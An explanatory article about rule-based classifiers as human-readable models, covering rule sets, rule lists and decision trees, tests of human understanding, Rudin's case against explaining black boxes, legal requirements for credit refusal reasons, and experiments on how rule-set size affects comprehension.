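# Rule-based classifiers as human-readable explanations: why they are chosen and what makes a rule set easy to inspect

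## What a rule-based classifier is and how understanding is measured

A rule-based classifier is a model that sorts cases into classes using if-then statements that a person can read. For example, it might sort loan applications into "approve" and "refuse". The statements refer to features, which are the recorded properties of a case. People can write the rules by hand, but most research concerns algorithms that learn them from past cases. Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021), in *Visualizing Rule Sets*, distinguish two uses: the rules may be the model that makes the decisions, or they may describe the behavior of another model that is too complex to read. In the second use, the rules are a surrogate, a simple model that imitates a more complex one and may misdescribe it. Rules that make the decisions cannot misdescribe the model because they are the model, but they can still misclassify cases.

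### Rules, rule sets and rule lists

The smallest part of such a model is the condition, one test on one feature, such as "age ≥ 60". A rule joins one or more conditions with "and" and gives the class to predict when all of them hold. Rule length is the number of conditions. A rule set is a collection of rules with no order, each of which a reader can take on its own; Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, in *Interpretable Decision Sets* (2016), call it a decision set. An invented model for loan applications has three rules and a default, which is the class for cases that no rule covers:

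- R1: if missed payments ≥ 2, refuse.
- R2: if debt ≥ 45% of income and time in the job < 2 years, refuse.
- R3: if savings ≥ 10,000 and missed payments ≤ 2, approve.
- Default: refer to a loan officer.

R1 has length 1, and R2 and R3 have length 2. To classify an applicant, a reader checks every rule and notes the ones whose conditions all hold.

| Applicant | Missed payments | Debt (share of income) | Years in job | Savings | Rules that apply | Result |
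|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 50% | 1 | 3,000 | R2 | refuse |
| B | 1 | 30% | 6 | 4,000 | none | refer to a loan officer |
| C | 2 | 20% | 5 | 12,000 | R1 and R3 | undecided |

Applicant A has no missed payments and little in savings, so R1 and R3 don't apply. But A has debt of 50% of income and one year in the job, which meets both conditions of R2. The application is refused, and a clerk can give R2 as the reason. Applicant B meets none of the three rules, so that application goes to the loan officer by default. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019) call rule-based models hybrids because the whole set is a global model, while the single rule that fires for a case is a local explanation.

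Applicant C needs more vocabulary. The coverage of a rule is the set of cases that satisfy all its conditions, so among these three applicants R2 covers A, while R1 and R3 both cover C. Two rules overlap when they cover the same case. Lakkaraju and colleagues write this as

overlap(r, r′) = cover(r) ∩ cover(r′),

which here gives overlap(R1, R3) = {C}. An overlap is a conflict only when the rules predict different classes. Someone with three missed payments, a debt of 50% of income and one year in the job satisfies R1 and R2 together, and it makes no difference, because both predict "refuse". For C the two rules disagree. They can do so at only one number of missed payments, since R1 requires at least two and R3 at most two, and then only when the applicant has savings of 10,000 or more.

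R2 and R3 can also conflict, although none of the three applicants satisfies both. A person with no missed payments, 15,000 in savings, a debt of 50% of income and one year in the job would. *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets* (Yang and van Leeuwen, 2024) distinguishes between a rule's region and its coverage. The region is a box in the space of all possible cases, defined by the rule's conditions, and the coverage is the set of cases in the data that fall inside it. A rule set may therefore have no conflicts on the data it was learned from and still produce one on the next applicant.

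A tie-break is a procedure for resolving conflicts between rules. The loan rules above have none, so C's result is undecided. The bank might rank R1 over R3 and refuse, or send every conflict to the loan officer. Lakkaraju and colleagues leave the choice to the user. In their experiments, they applied the rule with the highest F1 score on the training data. F1 combines how often a rule is right when it applies with how much of its class it covers. They gave uncovered cases the most common class. They describe such cases as infrequent, but the default or the tie-break was used for 14% to 22% of cases across their datasets, a large share for a reader who hopes to learn the model's behavior from the printed rules alone.

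A rule list, or decision list, resolves conflicts between rules by putting them in order. "Else if" joins each rule to the next, and the first rule that applies decides the outcome. In the order R1, R2, R3, applicant C is refused because R1 applies first. If R3 came first, C would get the loan. The order also changes what the lower rules mean. In the order R1, R2, R3, no applicant with two missed payments reaches R3, so its condition "missed payments ≤ 2" effectively means "missed payments ≤ 1".

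### Decision trees as rules that never overlap

A decision tree arranges conditions as a branching diagram. Each inner node tests one feature, each branch corresponds to one result of the test, and each leaf at the end of a branch carries a class. A case enters at the root and follows the branches to a single leaf. As Yuan and colleagues note, a path from root to leaf is a whole rule. The following six paths form a tree that makes the same decisions as the loan rules in the order R1, R2, R3:

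1. Missed payments ≥ 2: refuse.
2. Missed payments < 2, debt ≥ 45%, job < 2 years: refuse.
3. Missed payments < 2, debt ≥ 45%, job ≥ 2 years, savings ≥ 10,000: approve.
4. Missed payments < 2, debt ≥ 45%, job ≥ 2 years, savings < 10,000: refer.
5. Missed payments < 2, debt < 45%, savings ≥ 10,000: approve.
6. Missed payments < 2, debt < 45%, savings < 10,000: refer.

Every applicant satisfies exactly one of these six rules, so the tree needs neither a tie-break nor a default. No applicant can satisfy two rules, because any two paths split at some node, where one path includes a condition and the other includes its opposite. Paths 2 and 3, for example, split at the test on time in the job. Every applicant satisfies at least one rule because each test has a branch for every possible result.

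This makes the tree's rules longer. The six paths contain eighteen conditions, while the loan rules contain five. Some of the extra conditions don't help the reader. In path 2, "missed payments < 2" changes no decision, because an applicant with two or more missed payments is refused anyway. The condition is there only because the tree tests missed payments first. Drawn as a diagram, the same tree has only five tests, because the paths share their upper nodes. Yang and van Leeuwen observe that trees in general give a compact view of the whole model when drawn as diagrams, but that a rule extracted from a tree to explain one decision tends to be longer than necessary.

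According to Lakkaraju and colleagues, rule sets, rule lists and trees have the same expressive power because a rule set can reproduce the class boundaries of any list or tree. The choice among them therefore depends largely on how well readers understand each one.

### Comprehensibility, justifiability and plausibility

The term "interpretable" is vague about what readers get from a model. Fürnkranz and colleagues divide interpretability into three properties and define each by comparing two models.

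For a given task, one model is more comprehensible than another if a person makes fewer mistakes when applying it to new cases drawn at random from that task. Many researchers also measure how long the person takes. A model is more justifiable if it violates fewer of the constraints that follow from the user's prior knowledge. One such constraint is monotonicity, which requires that a feature count toward a class in one direction only. For example, more missed payments may count toward refusal but never toward approval. A model is more plausible if a user is more likely to accept it as satisfactory or right.

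A model can have some of these three properties without the others. Fürnkranz and colleagues imagine a model in which the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones. This model is comprehensible because it is easy to apply, but it is not justifiable because it doesn't fit what is known about weather. The loan model would have the same fault if R1 ended in "approve". A forecast that tomorrow will be about as warm as today is both comprehensible and justifiable, but few people would accept it as an explanation of the weather.

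In their subtler example, an algorithm learned rules that predict a high quality of living in a city. One rule required that the city had hosted the Olympic Summer Games, and another required that it had at least 18 bands and more than one airline founded in 2000. Anyone can apply either rule, and neither contradicts common knowledge, since big prosperous cities have plenty of bands and airlines. Users rated the Olympic rule highly and the other one poorly.

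Fürnkranz and colleagues treat each property as a prerequisite for the next. A person must comprehend a rule before checking it against what they know, and a rule that fails the check will not be plausible. This seems right for experts but is less certain for readers who know little about the subject, because they have little knowledge for a rule to contradict and may accept a false rule that sounds right. In any case, plausibility is not evidence of truth. In their experiments, the researchers told participants that they did not need to check whether the rules were correct, and asked only which of two rules seemed more plausible.

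### Tests of understanding

Comprehensibility can be tested, because an answer about what the model does is either right or wrong. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes the two test formats that later researchers adopted most often. In the first, forward simulation, a person receives an explanation and a case and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Suppose an applicant has one missed payment, a debt of 50% of income, three years in the job and 11,000 in savings. R2 does not apply because its condition on time in the job is not met, but R3 does, so the right answer is "approve". A participant who answers "refuse" because the debt looks high is judging the applicant instead of applying the model.

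Participants can also answer correctly by using outside knowledge. Almost anyone would guess "refuse" for an applicant with five missed payments without reading the rules. To prevent this, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, had participants use rule sets to recommend food and medicines to aliens, about whom nobody had prior beliefs. Lakkaraju and colleagues instead gave participants only part of a case and asked whether it was enough to be sure of the class. A reader of the loan rules who learns only that an applicant has two missed payments should answer no, because R3 would apply if the applicant had savings of 10,000.

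In counterfactual simulation, a person sees a case and its output and must say what change to the case would produce a different output. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) uses the term in this sense. For applicant B, raising savings from 4,000 to 10,000 is enough for R3 to apply. Applicant A is harder. If A pays the debt down to 40% of income, R2 no longer applies, but the case only goes to the loan officer, and approval also requires 10,000 in savings. The person has to do a new forward simulation for each change they consider. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025), a study of recommendations to groups, gives this as a possible reason why participants found its counterfactual questions difficult. They also took about twice as long on these questions as on forward simulation.

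The same name is also used for an easier task, in which the experimenter supplies the change. In the study by Lage and colleagues, participants had to say whether a given change to one observation would alter the correctness of a recommendation. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) describes a test in which people predict the output for an altered case. This kind of task is close to forward simulation with a second case, so a good score does not show that people could have found the change themselves.

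People inspecting a model often work in the opposite direction, starting with a class and asking which cases the model assigns to it. A loan officer, for example, may want to know what sort of applicant the model refuses. Lakkaraju and colleagues tested this by having participants write a short paragraph describing the patients to whom a model assigned a particular disease. A right answer had to explain all the rules for that disease, with every "and" and "or" correct. For "refuse" in the loan model, it would have to include both R1 and R2, and a careful reader would add that R3 sometimes conflicts with them. Because marking such answers takes judgment, two evaluators read each one independently, and the researchers discarded the roughly one in ten on which the evaluators disagreed.

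Most experimenters also record answer time. Lage and colleagues measured the seconds between a question appearing and the participant clicking the submit button. Time can distinguish two layouts when nearly everyone answers correctly with both, but it is hard to interpret without accuracy, since careless readers are quick. Lakkaraju and colleagues averaged the time for the written descriptions over correct answers only. Confidence can also be measured, as in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021), where participants rated their confidence in each prediction from 1 to 5. These ratings are informative when compared with accuracy, because a person who is confidently wrong about a model is unlikely to look at it again.

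Measures of understanding can disagree. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a forward simulation test in which highlighted stretches of a chart served as the explanation. Of the 23 people who saw fully correct highlights and predicted at least 80% of the outputs, only 12 could name the pattern behind them. Participants had to infer that pattern, whereas readers of a rule set can see the rules, so the gap between predicting and describing may well be smaller for rule sets. The result is still a reason to test understanding with more than one kind of question.

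Scores also depend on who takes the test. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three kinds of evaluation. The first tests domain experts on real tasks, and the second tests lay people on simplified tasks, which is cheaper and easier to control. The third involves no people and uses a formal property of the model, often the number of rules, as a proxy for interpretability. The value of such a proxy depends on how well earlier human experiments support it.

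### Why a self-rating is not a test

Asking people how well they understand a model is easier than running any of these tests, but it only measures how well they think they understand it. A reader may find R1, R2 and R3 individually clear and claim full understanding without noticing that the rules leave applicant C undecided. A forward simulation question about C would reveal that the reader had missed this.

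Psychologists call this kind of overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. People think they know how a complicated thing works until they have to explain it or use what they know. Chromik and colleagues looked for this illusion by showing 107 online participants explanations of loan default predictions, which indicated how much each feature had raised or lowered the prediction. After exploring the explanations, participants rated their understanding at 4.75 out of 7 on average. The rating barely changed after they took an eight-question test, but it fell to 3.64 after they saw their results. They had answered an average of 2.66 questions correctly, compared with the 1.86 expected from guessing.

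Baer and colleagues found something similar when they made explanations deliberately inaccurate. In the group with the worst explanations, people predicted the outputs about as well as chance, yet 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. When the explanations were fully correct, people's ratings of their understanding correlated weakly to moderately with how accurately they predicted the outputs. Conversely, the survey *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) cites work in which explanations that exposed a model's inner workings improved tested understanding but had no significant effect on how well people felt they understood.

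Ratings are an appropriate way to find out what a model is like to work with. Lage and colleagues asked participants to rate how easy each explanation was to use, and collected the rating before telling them whether their answer was right.

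## Why rules are often chosen when people must read the model

Researchers have long treated rules as the obvious choice when people must read a model, though Fürnkranz and colleagues object that many take the readability of rules for granted. The five main arguments for choosing rules are each valid up to a point. The most widely debated is the argument against explaining a complicated model with a simpler one, but it supports other readable models as much as it supports rules.

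### Familiar features and visible thresholds

A rule names features as they appear in the records, in their usual units. A loan officer who reads "debt ≥ 45% of income" knows what the figure measures and can check it against an applicant's file. A neural network may spread the same information over millions of weights, none of which means anything to the officer.

Short rules also need few inputs, so clerical errors are less likely. Cynthia Rudin makes this point in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), using the example of COMPAS, a proprietary score with more than 130 inputs that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 inputs has about a 73% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with about 3% for a form with three inputs.

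Readers can also see what a rule leaves out. COMPAS doesn't account for how serious the current charge is, and Rudin thinks many judges may not know this. A judge with the rules on paper would notice that this factor was missing and could weigh it separately.

A drawback of visible thresholds is that people can aim for them. Rudin argues that a model open to gaming was probably badly designed, since whatever improves a credit score ought to make the borrower more creditworthy. Paying off debt does, but changing a feature that is only correlated with repayment may not. For example, R3 in the loan model approves applicants with at least 10,000 in savings and at most two missed payments, so someone could meet the savings requirement by borrowing money from a relative for a week.

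### Rules that experts can change one at a time

Domain experts can curate, update and refine the rules themselves, which Sirocchi and Verda (2025) count as an advantage of rule-based systems in *Enhancing interpretability of rule-based classifiers through feature graphs*. If the bank decides that a short time in a job no longer signals risk, it can delete R2, which refuses applicants with high debt and a new job. Only decisions about applicants R2 covered can then change, whereas removing a feature from a points score would change the total of everyone for whom that feature counted. An expert can also dispute R2 without rejecting R1.

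This independence is complete only when rules don't interact. In a rule list, or in a rule set with conflicts, deleting one rule can change which other rule decides a case. Size also makes a model harder to understand. Sirocchi and Verda report that clinical rule models often grow to hundreds of rules, and that an expert can then still read each rule but can no longer tell which features or combinations of features matter most. They address this by drawing a graph that links features that work together in the same rules. The graph helps, but readers of a very large rule set then need an explanation of the rules too.

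### One model for the overview and the single decision

The double role of a rule set, as a global model and a source of local explanations, is useful to a lender that must justify its refusals. Rudin gives the example of one that refuses a loan if any of these holds:

- the credit history is too short and there is at least one bad past trade;
- there are at least four bad past trades;
- there is at least one recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades.

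Even if the model had hundreds of such rules, the lender would need to show a refused applicant only one. An applicant who meets both conditions of the third rule, for example, would be refused regardless of the rest of her credit history.

In this example, one rule is enough to explain a refusal because every rule predicts refusal, so no other rule can overturn it. Rudin also assumes that the lender doesn't have to justify approvals. A full explanation of an approval would have to list every rule and say that none applied, so it would be as long as the model itself.

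When a model has rules for more than one class, the rule that applies may not be a sufficient reason. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, set a strict standard for sufficiency. Take a case v that the model κ assigns to class c. A group of features X explains the prediction only if every possible case x that agrees with v on those features gets the same class:

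for all x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i in X, then κ(x) = c.

By this standard, R3 does not fully explain an approval in the loan model, because another applicant with the same missed payments and savings could also satisfy R2, which conflicts with R3. Siala and colleagues found such conflicts or redundant conditions in the rule sets that well-known learning tools produce. Before quoting one rule as the reason, a reader should therefore check that no rule for another class can apply at the same time.

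### A form that hospitals and offices already use

Doctors and clerks often work from written rules, so a rule-based model looks familiar to them. Sirocchi, Suffian and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Machine Learning Models against Clinical Protocols for Enhanced Interpretability*, take two rules from public health guidance on type 2 diabetes. A body mass index (BMI) of at least 30 together with a blood glucose of at least 126 mg/dL indicates diabetes, while a BMI of at most 25 with a glucose of at most 100 mg/dL indicates a healthy patient. A doctor can compare the thresholds in a learned rule directly with these.

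The comparison matters because, according to Sirocchi and colleagues, a hospital may reject a more accurate model for either of two reasons. The model may fail on patients whom the existing protocol handles correctly, which could create liability, or it may rely on relationships that contradict medical knowledge. To measure the first problem, they propose relative accuracy, which is the share of the protocol's correct cases that the new model also gets right.

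The likeness is limited, because the two diabetes rules don't cover a patient with a BMI of 27, whatever the glucose level. A doctor then uses judgment, but a classifier that must classify every patient needs a default. Doctors are also familiar with scoring systems, which add or subtract points for each risk factor. Rudin points out that physicians have developed hundreds of them. Familiarity is therefore a reason to choose whichever form the existing policy uses.

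### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin uses "black box" to mean a model that is secret or too complicated for anyone to understand. People commonly use a separate method to produce a post-hoc explanation after the black box has been built, often by fitting a surrogate, a second model that approximates the first. Rudin argues that people should instead use a readable model for high-stakes decisions.

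Her central argument is that a surrogate must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the black box on every case, nobody would need the black box. A surrogate that agrees with the black box on 90% of cases explains the other 10% incorrectly, and a person reading one explanation can't tell whether it is correct.

Even a surrogate that matches the model's outputs can explain it wrongly, because it can reach the same predictions from different features. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that race was a factor in the linear model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a surrogate can use race to imitate a model that uses only age and criminal history. Rudin argues that the linear model could not establish what COMPAS computes, though she does not conclude that COMPAS is fair. A surrogate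 made of rules has the same weakness, and its readability may make its errors more persuasive. Siala and colleagues also found that Anchor, a popular tool that explains single predictions with rules, produces rules that conflict with one another.

Rudin then offers a readable alternative to COMPAS. An algorithm called CORELS learned this rule list from records in Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest within two years.
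2. Else if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses, predict arrest.
3. Else if the person has more than three prior offenses, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The list is about as accurate as COMPAS on those records. A defense lawyer can see at once that the first rule treats young men differently from young women, and can object to it. Rudin doubts that companies will offer such models unprompted, because they have no obvious way to charge for four lines of text. She therefore suggests a mandate that, for certain high-stakes decisions, no organization may deploy a black box where a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task.

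Little of Rudin's argument is specific to rules. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition whose entrants had to build a black box for predicting credit default and then explain it. One team instead submitted a readable additive model, which sums a separate contribution from each feature, and won a prize. Rudin's argument gives a reason to prefer rules that make the decision over rules that imitate a black box, but no reason to prefer rules over a readable additive model.

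### Replies to Rudin

The philosophers Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) argue in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* that post-hoc explanations help even though they only approximate the black box. They note that human experts also give reasons that don't match how they reached a judgment, and people still rely on them. They cite an experiment in which radiologists working with an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions when the system highlighted the relevant parts of the X-ray. They also report less favorable findings: in one experiment, explanations with no information in them produced about as much self-reported trust as real ones, and in another, explanations made teams of people and AI perform worse. The evidence supports a benefit under some conditions, and the X-ray result comes from a field where rules are hardly an alternative.

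Hatherley and colleagues give an example of how an unfaithful reason can mislead. A manager rejects an upgrade, citing lack of budget, but is really worried about how the change would affect their own role. Lack of budget is a good justification, but finding the money would not change the decision. Similarly, a refused borrower who pays down debt because a surrogate model identified it as the reason may still be refused.

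A related reply, *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), argues that confirmation bias affects human experts too, and recommends validating post-hoc explanations systematically instead of abandoning them for purely rule-based approaches. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) raises the more practical objection that some organizations depend on older systems they cannot open or rebuild, so only post-hoc methods are available to them. It also cites a study of two public policy problems in which readable models were not necessarily more explainable than black boxes.

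Whether a surrogate is good enough may depend on who wants the explanation. According to *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), post-hoc explanations are useful where everyone shares a goal, as when engineers look for faults in their own model, but fail where interests conflict. For example, a lender chooses the explanation method, and an applicant who wants to contest the result has nothing to check the explanation against, because a complicated model contains no single true reason. The paper argues that readable models should be harder to manipulate, but reports no known research testing them in such disputes. This distinction explains much of the disagreement over surrogates, since the benefits that Hatherley and colleagues describe arise mostly among doctors who want the same outcome as the hospital, while Rudin's main examples involve defendants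 and borrowers.

### Why an accurate readable model may exist

Rudin's proposal depends on finding a readable model that is accurate enough. Later theoretical work asks when one should exist. It starts from an observation by the statistician Leo Breiman, who called it the Rashomon effect: for many datasets, a large number of different models have nearly the same error. The Rashomon set contains all the models whose error is within a small margin θ of the best:

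{f : error(f) ≤ error(best) + θ}.

*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives conditions under which the Rashomon set, a set of accurate models, must contain simple ones, so an analyst can know they exist before searching for them. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) gives a geometric explanation. It treats models as points, with similar models close together, and assumes that every complicated model has a simpler one within a distance δ. If the Rashomon set is large enough to hold several separate balls of radius δ, each ball contains at least one simple model, which is accurate because it lies inside the set. The set therefore contains at least as many accurate simple models as it holds separate balls.

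Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that noise enlarges the set of models that perform about equally well. When chance affects the outcomes, as it does with loan defaults, complicated models fit random patterns in the training data and do worse on new cases. The analyst then restricts the search to simpler models, and a larger share of those belong to the set. The effect may be much weaker when the inputs determine the answer. For example, a photograph determines whether a chair is visible in it, and a complicated network can keep improving at detecting one.

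The argument is about whether a good small rule set exists, and finding the best one is computationally hard. The argument also implies that two equally accurate rule sets may refuse the same applicant for different reasons, one because of debt and the other because of savings. This is a problem for anyone who reads rules to learn about the world, since each reason accurately describes its own model but neither shows what causes people to default. Breiman used this effect to argue against drawing conclusions about how nature works from a fitted model. Rudin agrees that these models don't show causes, but sees the choice between them as an opportunity because experts can pick whichever accurate model makes most sense to them.

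### Present use and the legal demand for reasons

Sirocchi and Verda report that rule-based systems are still widely used in clinical decision support, where they help staff apply guidelines and treatment protocols. They also write that most predictive systems in health care are still rule-based, but they give no figure, and Verda works for the software company Rulex. The field is changing, however. Hatherley and colleagues report that regulatory approvals of medical AI have accelerated rapidly and that its clinical use has risen steeply since 2018.

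Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders that refuse credit to give applicants specific reasons or notice of their right to receive them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau explains this requirement in its official commentary, still online in August 2026, which says that lenders must disclose the principal reasons but sets no fixed number. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from America's Credit Unions, quotes the regulation's rule that lenders may not cite only their internal standards or a low score. Lenders need not describe how or why a factor counted, so "length of residence" is enough without adding that the period was too short.

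A rule therefore gives more detail than the law requires. If R2 leads to a refusal, the lender could cite debt relative to income and length of employment without disclosing the thresholds of 45% and two years. A lender with a black-box model can also comply, provided it identifies the principal factors correctly. An unfaithful surrogate may identify the wrong ones, which makes it a legal risk as well as a technical one.

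The CFPB published circulars about these notices in 2022 and 2023, the first specifically on credit decisions by complex algorithms. It withdrew both on May 12, 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*, but this left the regulation's own requirement in place. Other parts of Regulation B are in dispute. In October 2026, two organizations sued the CFPB for eliminating or narrowing three of the regulation's protections, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

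When a consumer report contributes to a refusal, lenders must also name the company that supplied it, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). The same article covers a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending. Readable rules help only partly in spotting such proxies. Anyone can see that R2 uses time in the job, but checking whether that condition mainly affects one group of applicants requires data about the applicants.

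Starting January 1, 2027, Colorado will require banks to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data that AI used to deny a loan or account, and let them correct errors, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). The state has since adopted rules that extend its definition of financial services to loan servicing and debt collection, according to *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026). These disclosures concern the data more than the logic, so a model with four features keeps them short whether or not it consists of rules.

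The European Union AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. An amendment postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026). Rudin worries that laws that grant a right to an explanation achieve little if an unfaithful explanation can satisfy them.

### Where rules are a poor fit

Rules work poorly when many features each contribute a little. Suppose a bank recognizes ten equally important warning signs and refuses any applicant who shows at least five. A score can express this policy in one line by counting the signs and refusing at five or more. A set of refusal rules needs 252 rules with five conditions each, one for every possible group of five signs, and a reader would be very unlikely to recover the simple policy from that list.

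Gradual effects of a single feature cause similar trouble. Rudin gives the example of reoffending, where the risk should fall with age and then level off. An additive model can represent this as a curve. Rules can only approximate the curve in steps, and each step added for a closer fit requires another condition or rule.

Images lack the meaningful features that rules need. A condition such as "brightness of pixel 4,017 ≥ 0.6" is precise but meaningless to a person. Words are more readable than pixels, but a word's contribution depends on the rest of the sentence, which a test for the word alone ignores. Neural networks dominate both image and text classification. For images, Rudin's preferred alternative is a network that compares parts of a picture with parts of training pictures, for example a bird's throat with the throat of a known sparrow, and decides by adding up the similarities.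 Its explanations are part of its calculation, as with rules, but it contains no rules that a person could print and check.

Thresholds also treat nearly identical people differently. For a man with no prior offenses, the Broward County list predicts an arrest on the last day he is 20 and no arrest on his 21st birthday. Any model that must answer yes or no has a boundary like this, and a score with a cutoff can also separate two people who differ by one point. But in a score, a strong record on other features can make up for narrowly missing one threshold, while in a rule, a single condition can reverse the decision however comfortably the person meets the others. Scores built from thresholds can still change sharply. In an arrest-risk score that Rudin presents, one additional point raises the estimated risk from 26.9% to 50%.

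## How the number and length of rules affect comprehension

A model with 252 rules is too long for anyone to take in, while the loan model's three rules would fit on a card. Most learned rule sets fall between these sizes, and their designers must decide how much a reader can manage, since removing rules can reduce accuracy. In most experiments, extra rules slow people down more than they cause mistakes, and some kinds of complexity slow them much more than others.

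### Ways of counting

Four common measures of a rule set's size are the number of rules, the mean rule length, the total number of conditions and the number of distinct features. The loan model has three rules, five conditions and four distinct features, so its mean rule length is 5/3, or about 1.67. Yuan and colleagues also list the length of the longest rule, the amount of overlap and the number of distinct values a condition can take. They wrote in 2021 that nobody had fully investigated how these measures affect understanding.

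The mean of 1.67 conditions per rule applies when each rule is read on its own. If the rules form a list and each rule also includes the conditions above it, R1 has one condition, R2 has three and R3 has five, so the mean rises to 3, even though the written rules differ only in the words "else if". The tree that makes the same decisions gives two more ways of counting.

| Way of counting | Rules | Conditions | Mean rule length |
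|---|---|---|---|
| Rule set, each rule on its own | 3 | 5 | 1.67 |
| Rule list, each rule with the conditions above it | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Tree, each path written out as a rule | 6 | 18 | 3 |
| Tree drawn as a diagram | 6 leaves | 5 tests | – |

The right way to count conditions depends on the reader's task. Someone who wants to know exactly which applicants R3 approves in the list has to consider all five conditions. Someone who is only classifying applicants may find the list quicker than the set, because an applicant with three missed payments meets R1 and the reader of the list can stop there, while the reader of the set must still check whether R3 conflicts. A claim that one model has shorter rules than another is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers counted conditions the same way in both.

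Conditions that list several values cause a similar problem. *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (Wang, 2017) gives the example of a rule that covers people who live in California, Texas, Arizona or Oregon and are married or divorced. This is one rule with two conditions. If each condition could name only one value, covering the same group would require eight rules with sixteen conditions in total.

### Experiments with alien meals and medicines

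Two sets of experiments by largely the same team varied the complexity of rule sets one property at a time. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes the earlier set. *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes the later one, which is the study of aliens mentioned earlier. In both, the researchers wrote the rule sets by hand. A typical line was "calm or nodding and sunny → spices or vegetables and grains", which meant that an alien who was calm, or who was nodding in sunny weather, wanted either spices or both vegetables and grains. This line contains two rules, because each "or" among the conditions adds another rule. A dictionary on the screen listed the foods in each group, such as bagels, rice and pasta for grains.

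The researchers varied three things:

- **Model size.** The rule sets had 2, 5 or 10 lines in the later study and 2, 6 or 10 in the earlier one. The output of each line, meaning the part after the arrow, had two or five terms.
- **New concepts.** The rule sets contained between one and five invented concepts. For example, one line might define "windy" as "checking the news or coughing", and later lines would then refer to "windy". In another version, the researchers left the concept unnamed and wrote "checking the news or coughing" wherever it applied.
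- **Repeated terms.** The facts given about the alien appeared in the rule set up to five times each.

The researchers lengthened the outputs because participants could scan the conditions for relevant words but had to read an output in full. As a result, these experiments don't directly measure how adding a condition to a rule affects comprehension, although rule length usually means the number of conditions.

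Narayanan and colleagues used a single task, verification, in which participants saw an alien, its rule set and a recommendation, and judged whether the recommendation fitted the rules. Lage and colleagues added forward simulation and a question about whether replacing one fact would change the answer. Both teams recruited online workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk and told them to put accuracy first and speed second. They excluded people who failed the practice questions and a few who took many minutes over a single answer. This left 452 of 600 participants in the earlier study and 367 of 900 in the later one.

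The table gives the estimated change in answer time, in seconds, for correct answers. "n.s." marks estimates that were not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

| Change to the rule set | Narayanan and colleagues, meals | Narayanan and colleagues, medicines | Lage and colleagues, meals | Lage and colleagues, medicines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.8 | +3.3 | +1.0 (n.s.) | +1.2 |
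| One more term in each output | +1.3 (n.s.) | +1.7 (n.s.) | +1.6 (n.s.) | +2.4 |
| One more new concept | +8.4 | +4.6 | +5.9 | +6.0 |
| Concepts written out instead of named | −15.3 | −11.8 | −7.9 | −13.0 |
| One more repetition of each fact | +2.4 | +2.1 (n.s.) | +0.9 (n.s.) | +1.9 (n.s.) |

New concepts added the most time. By the later study's estimates, going from one concept to five added about 24 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added eight or nine. Repeated terms added a few seconds at most. According to the later paper's text, model size had a significant effect only for meals, but the p-values in its table show the reverse, so the two domains are probably swapped in the text.

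The comparison may overstate how much harder new concepts are than extra lines, because participants needed every concept to reach the answer but could skip many lines in a ten-line rule set. Part of the difference may therefore reflect how many steps of reasoning the answer required. A long rule set in which most rules are easy to rule out could be less demanding than a short one in which each rule depends on another.

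Participants were faster when the full phrase stayed in the line than when a named concept replaced it, although the researchers had expected the shorter names to save time. Lage and colleagues suggest that people may prefer to work through one long line instead of two short ones, or that the extra definitions made the rule set harder to scan. The names may also have slowed people down because they had no obvious link to their meanings, as with coughing and wind. In the loan model, a bank could define "overstretched" as having debt of at least 45% of income and less than two years in the job, and shorten R2 to "if overstretched, refuse". If only one rule used the term, the definition would probably slow readers down. A familiar term that appeared in twenty rules might be worth defining, but these experiments did not test that.

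Complexity had much less effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues found that none of the three kinds had a significant effect. In the earlier study's medicine domain, longer rule sets lowered accuracy, while additional concepts raised it, possibly because they forced people to concentrate. Since the instructions put accuracy first, participants could take longer to avoid mistakes. A doctor or loan officer under time pressure might not take that extra time. In pilot tests, time limits greatly reduced accuracy because people guessed rather than run out of time.

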